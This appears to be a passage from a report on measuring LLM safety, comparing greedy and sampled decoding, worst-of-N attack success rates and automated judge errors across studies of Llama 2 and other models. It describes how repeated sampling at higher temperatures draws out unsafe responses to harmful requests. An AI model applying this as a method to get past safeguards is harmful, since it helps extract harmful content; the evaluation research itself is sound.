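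Greedy labels can also be less repeatable than they were for Llama-3.1-8B. Latif and colleagues compared the original VibeThinker-3B with three versions they had trained further for safety. The first used evolution strategies (ES), which try random changes to the weights. The second used ESPG, which adds a penalty to ES for moving far from the original weights. The third used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses in two greedy runs with the same recorded settings, and in a test with eight sampled responses per prompt at T = 0.6. Each test used 200 prompts.

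| Version | Greedy, run A | Greedy, run B | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0 | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| ES | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| ESPG | 5.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| GRPO | 10.0 | 5.5 | 15.2 |

GRPO training appears to make the original model less safe in run A but the safest of the four in run B. At most one response in 100 was identical in the two runs. The judge can't have caused much of this difference, because when the researchers had it label each of run B's responses five times, its labels nearly always agreed. They therefore based their conclusions on the sampled responses, where GRPO made no clear difference and ESPG lowered the unsafe rate by 5.5 points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.6).

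The original model also looks safer with greedy decoding than with sampling, probably in part because of unfinished responses. In run B, which used greedy decoding, it gave a final answer to only 145 of the 200 prompts, while 97% of its sampled responses had one. The gap is smaller among final answers, with 11.0% of the greedy ones unsafe compared with about 17% of the sampled ones. Part of the remaining gap may be because the prompts it answered in the greedy run were easier to refuse.

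### The worst of many responses

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, measured how the apparent effect of temperature depends on whether attack success is averaged over responses or judged by the worst one. They tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests with 49 combinations of decoding settings, and drew 49 responses to each request at every combination, for a total of 240,100 responses per model. From these responses they calculated the average attack success rate for one response and the rate for the worst of 49.

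The average rate stayed at around 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the worst-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose and as wider top-k and top-p settings let in more tokens. As the temperature rose, many requests that had often succeeded became less likely to succeed, and many that had practically never succeeded gained a small chance. These changes cancelled out in the average, but the worst-of-49 rate rose because a request with a small chance of succeeding on each attempt is much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

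The table shows the size of the effect for an imaginary set of 100 requests. In each row, 20 requests have a high risk, the other 80 have a low risk, and the average risk is 20%.

| Risk on 20 requests | Risk on the other 80 | Average, one response | At least one in 5 | At least one in 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 96% | 1% | 20% | 24% | 51% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% | 38% | 94% |

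The first row resembles greedy decoding, where extra attempts return the same text. A 1% risk on the other 80 requests more than doubles the worst-of-49 rate, yet the average stays the same if the high-risk requests become only slightly safer.

These results partly contradict a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues claimed that certain decoding settings make models more vulnerable. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 0.31 for a rival method. But for their method they drew 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The rival method's rate was based on one response per request. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time.

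Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high rate comes from combining many attempts with settings that produce varied text. Most settings are about equally risky when a user sends a request once, but the choice of settings matters when someone sends it 49 times. The earlier claim therefore holds for the worst case but not for the average.

Their paper gives another example, using 160 requests from a different benchmark. The benchmark's creators had reported that Llama 2 7B fulfilled 31% of the unmodified requests with one response each. When Chouldechova and her co-workers drew 50 responses to each request at T = 2.0, the model fulfilled 83% of them at least once. That figure probably overstates the danger, because the same paper shows that some of these supposedly harmful requests are innocuous, such as a question about how to use dating apps successfully. Text at T = 2.0 is also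 likely to be damaged, which makes labels less reliable. The comparison still shows that a worst-of-50 rate and a single-response rate can't be ranked together.

The effect of repeated sampling depends on how unevenly the risk is spread across prompts and models. In Larsen's data, about 6% of all responses were fully compliant. If every combination of prompt and model had carried that same risk, 72% of the 3,504 combinations would have produced at least one fully compliant response in 20. Only 454 (13%) did, and on average about half of the responses in those combinations were fully compliant. Most of the full compliance therefore came from requests that a model fulfils often, and three or four responses would usually have exposed them. Larsen tested temperatures only up to 1.0, and the differences between Llama 2 and these newer models may also matter.

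### One hundred responses to each request

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a single temperature, T = 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests from AdvBench without changing the wording, and had it answer each one 100 times.

Three automated judges assessed the responses. The simplest checks whether a response contains a phrase from a list of common refusals. Another is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third is Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's published criteria. Under these criteria, a response is unsafe if it doesn't refuse and its ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5, add up to more than 6.

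| Judge | Unsafe, one response per request | Unsafe at least once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase found | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual check | Not reported | About 42% |

All three judges gave the model a perfect safety score when it answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times, even the strictest automated judge found at least one unsafe response to half of the requests. The experiment used a single temperature and had no greedy run, so it shows the effect of repeated sampling but not of temperature.

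A perfect score with one response per request isn't surprising for a model with these risks. If every request had the same chance of an unsafe response, the manual figure of 42% would imply a 0.54% chance per response. There would then be a 76% chance that single responses to 50 requests were all safe. If the risk varied between requests, the average would have to be above 0.54% to produce the same 42%.

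The manual figure is the most believable of the four, but it is only an estimate. The criteria were one author's subjective judgment, and the paper describes the result as an informal observation. The manual labels mostly agreed with Qwen3-30B on the cases it had marked unsafe. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment, and with only 50 requests, a result of 42% has a margin of error of about 14 points for other requests of the same kind. They don't establish how many of the additional failures reflect harmful knowledge that the model usually withholds and how many are incoherent text that the judge counted as failures.

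The refusal-phrase check clearly overstates how many responses are unsafe. The researchers found incoherent responses that contained words from the request without answering it. The check classifies such text as unsafe because it has no refusal phrase, but the same text would count as a refusal under SORRY-Bench's rules. Garbled text can therefore raise or lower a safety score, depending on the judge.

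False alarms, which already affect Safe@5 more than Safe@1, can make up most of a worst-of-100 failure rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 63% of requests. Checking flagged responses by hand therefore matters much more for a worst-of-100 rate than for an average.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge's mistakes can also distort a comparison between two models, even if it is equally accurate on both. For one response per request, the expected measured rate is

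measured rate = (share of unsafe responses caught) × a + (share of safe responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − a)

where a is the true attack success rate. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their measured rates are 46% and 60%. Temperature could create the same kind of bias within a single model if the judge makes different mistakes on coherent and damaged text, which is one possible reason for the conflicting OLMo results above T = 1.

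Drawing 100 responses to every request takes a lot of computation, so evaluators would like to predict the worst case from a smaller test. The imaginary requests with an average risk of 20% show why this is difficult. With five responses each, the first two rows of that table differ by only four requests in 100, a difference that chance could easily hide. With 49 responses, they differ by 31. A small test therefore provides almost no information about the requests that determine the result of a large one.

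Forecasting therefore requires an assumption about how risk is distributed among requests that showed no failures. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small set to a larger set of different requests. A forecast for 100 responses to the same request also has to specify the temperature, because the Llama 2 experiments show that the low-risk requests can change with temperature while the average stays at 20%.
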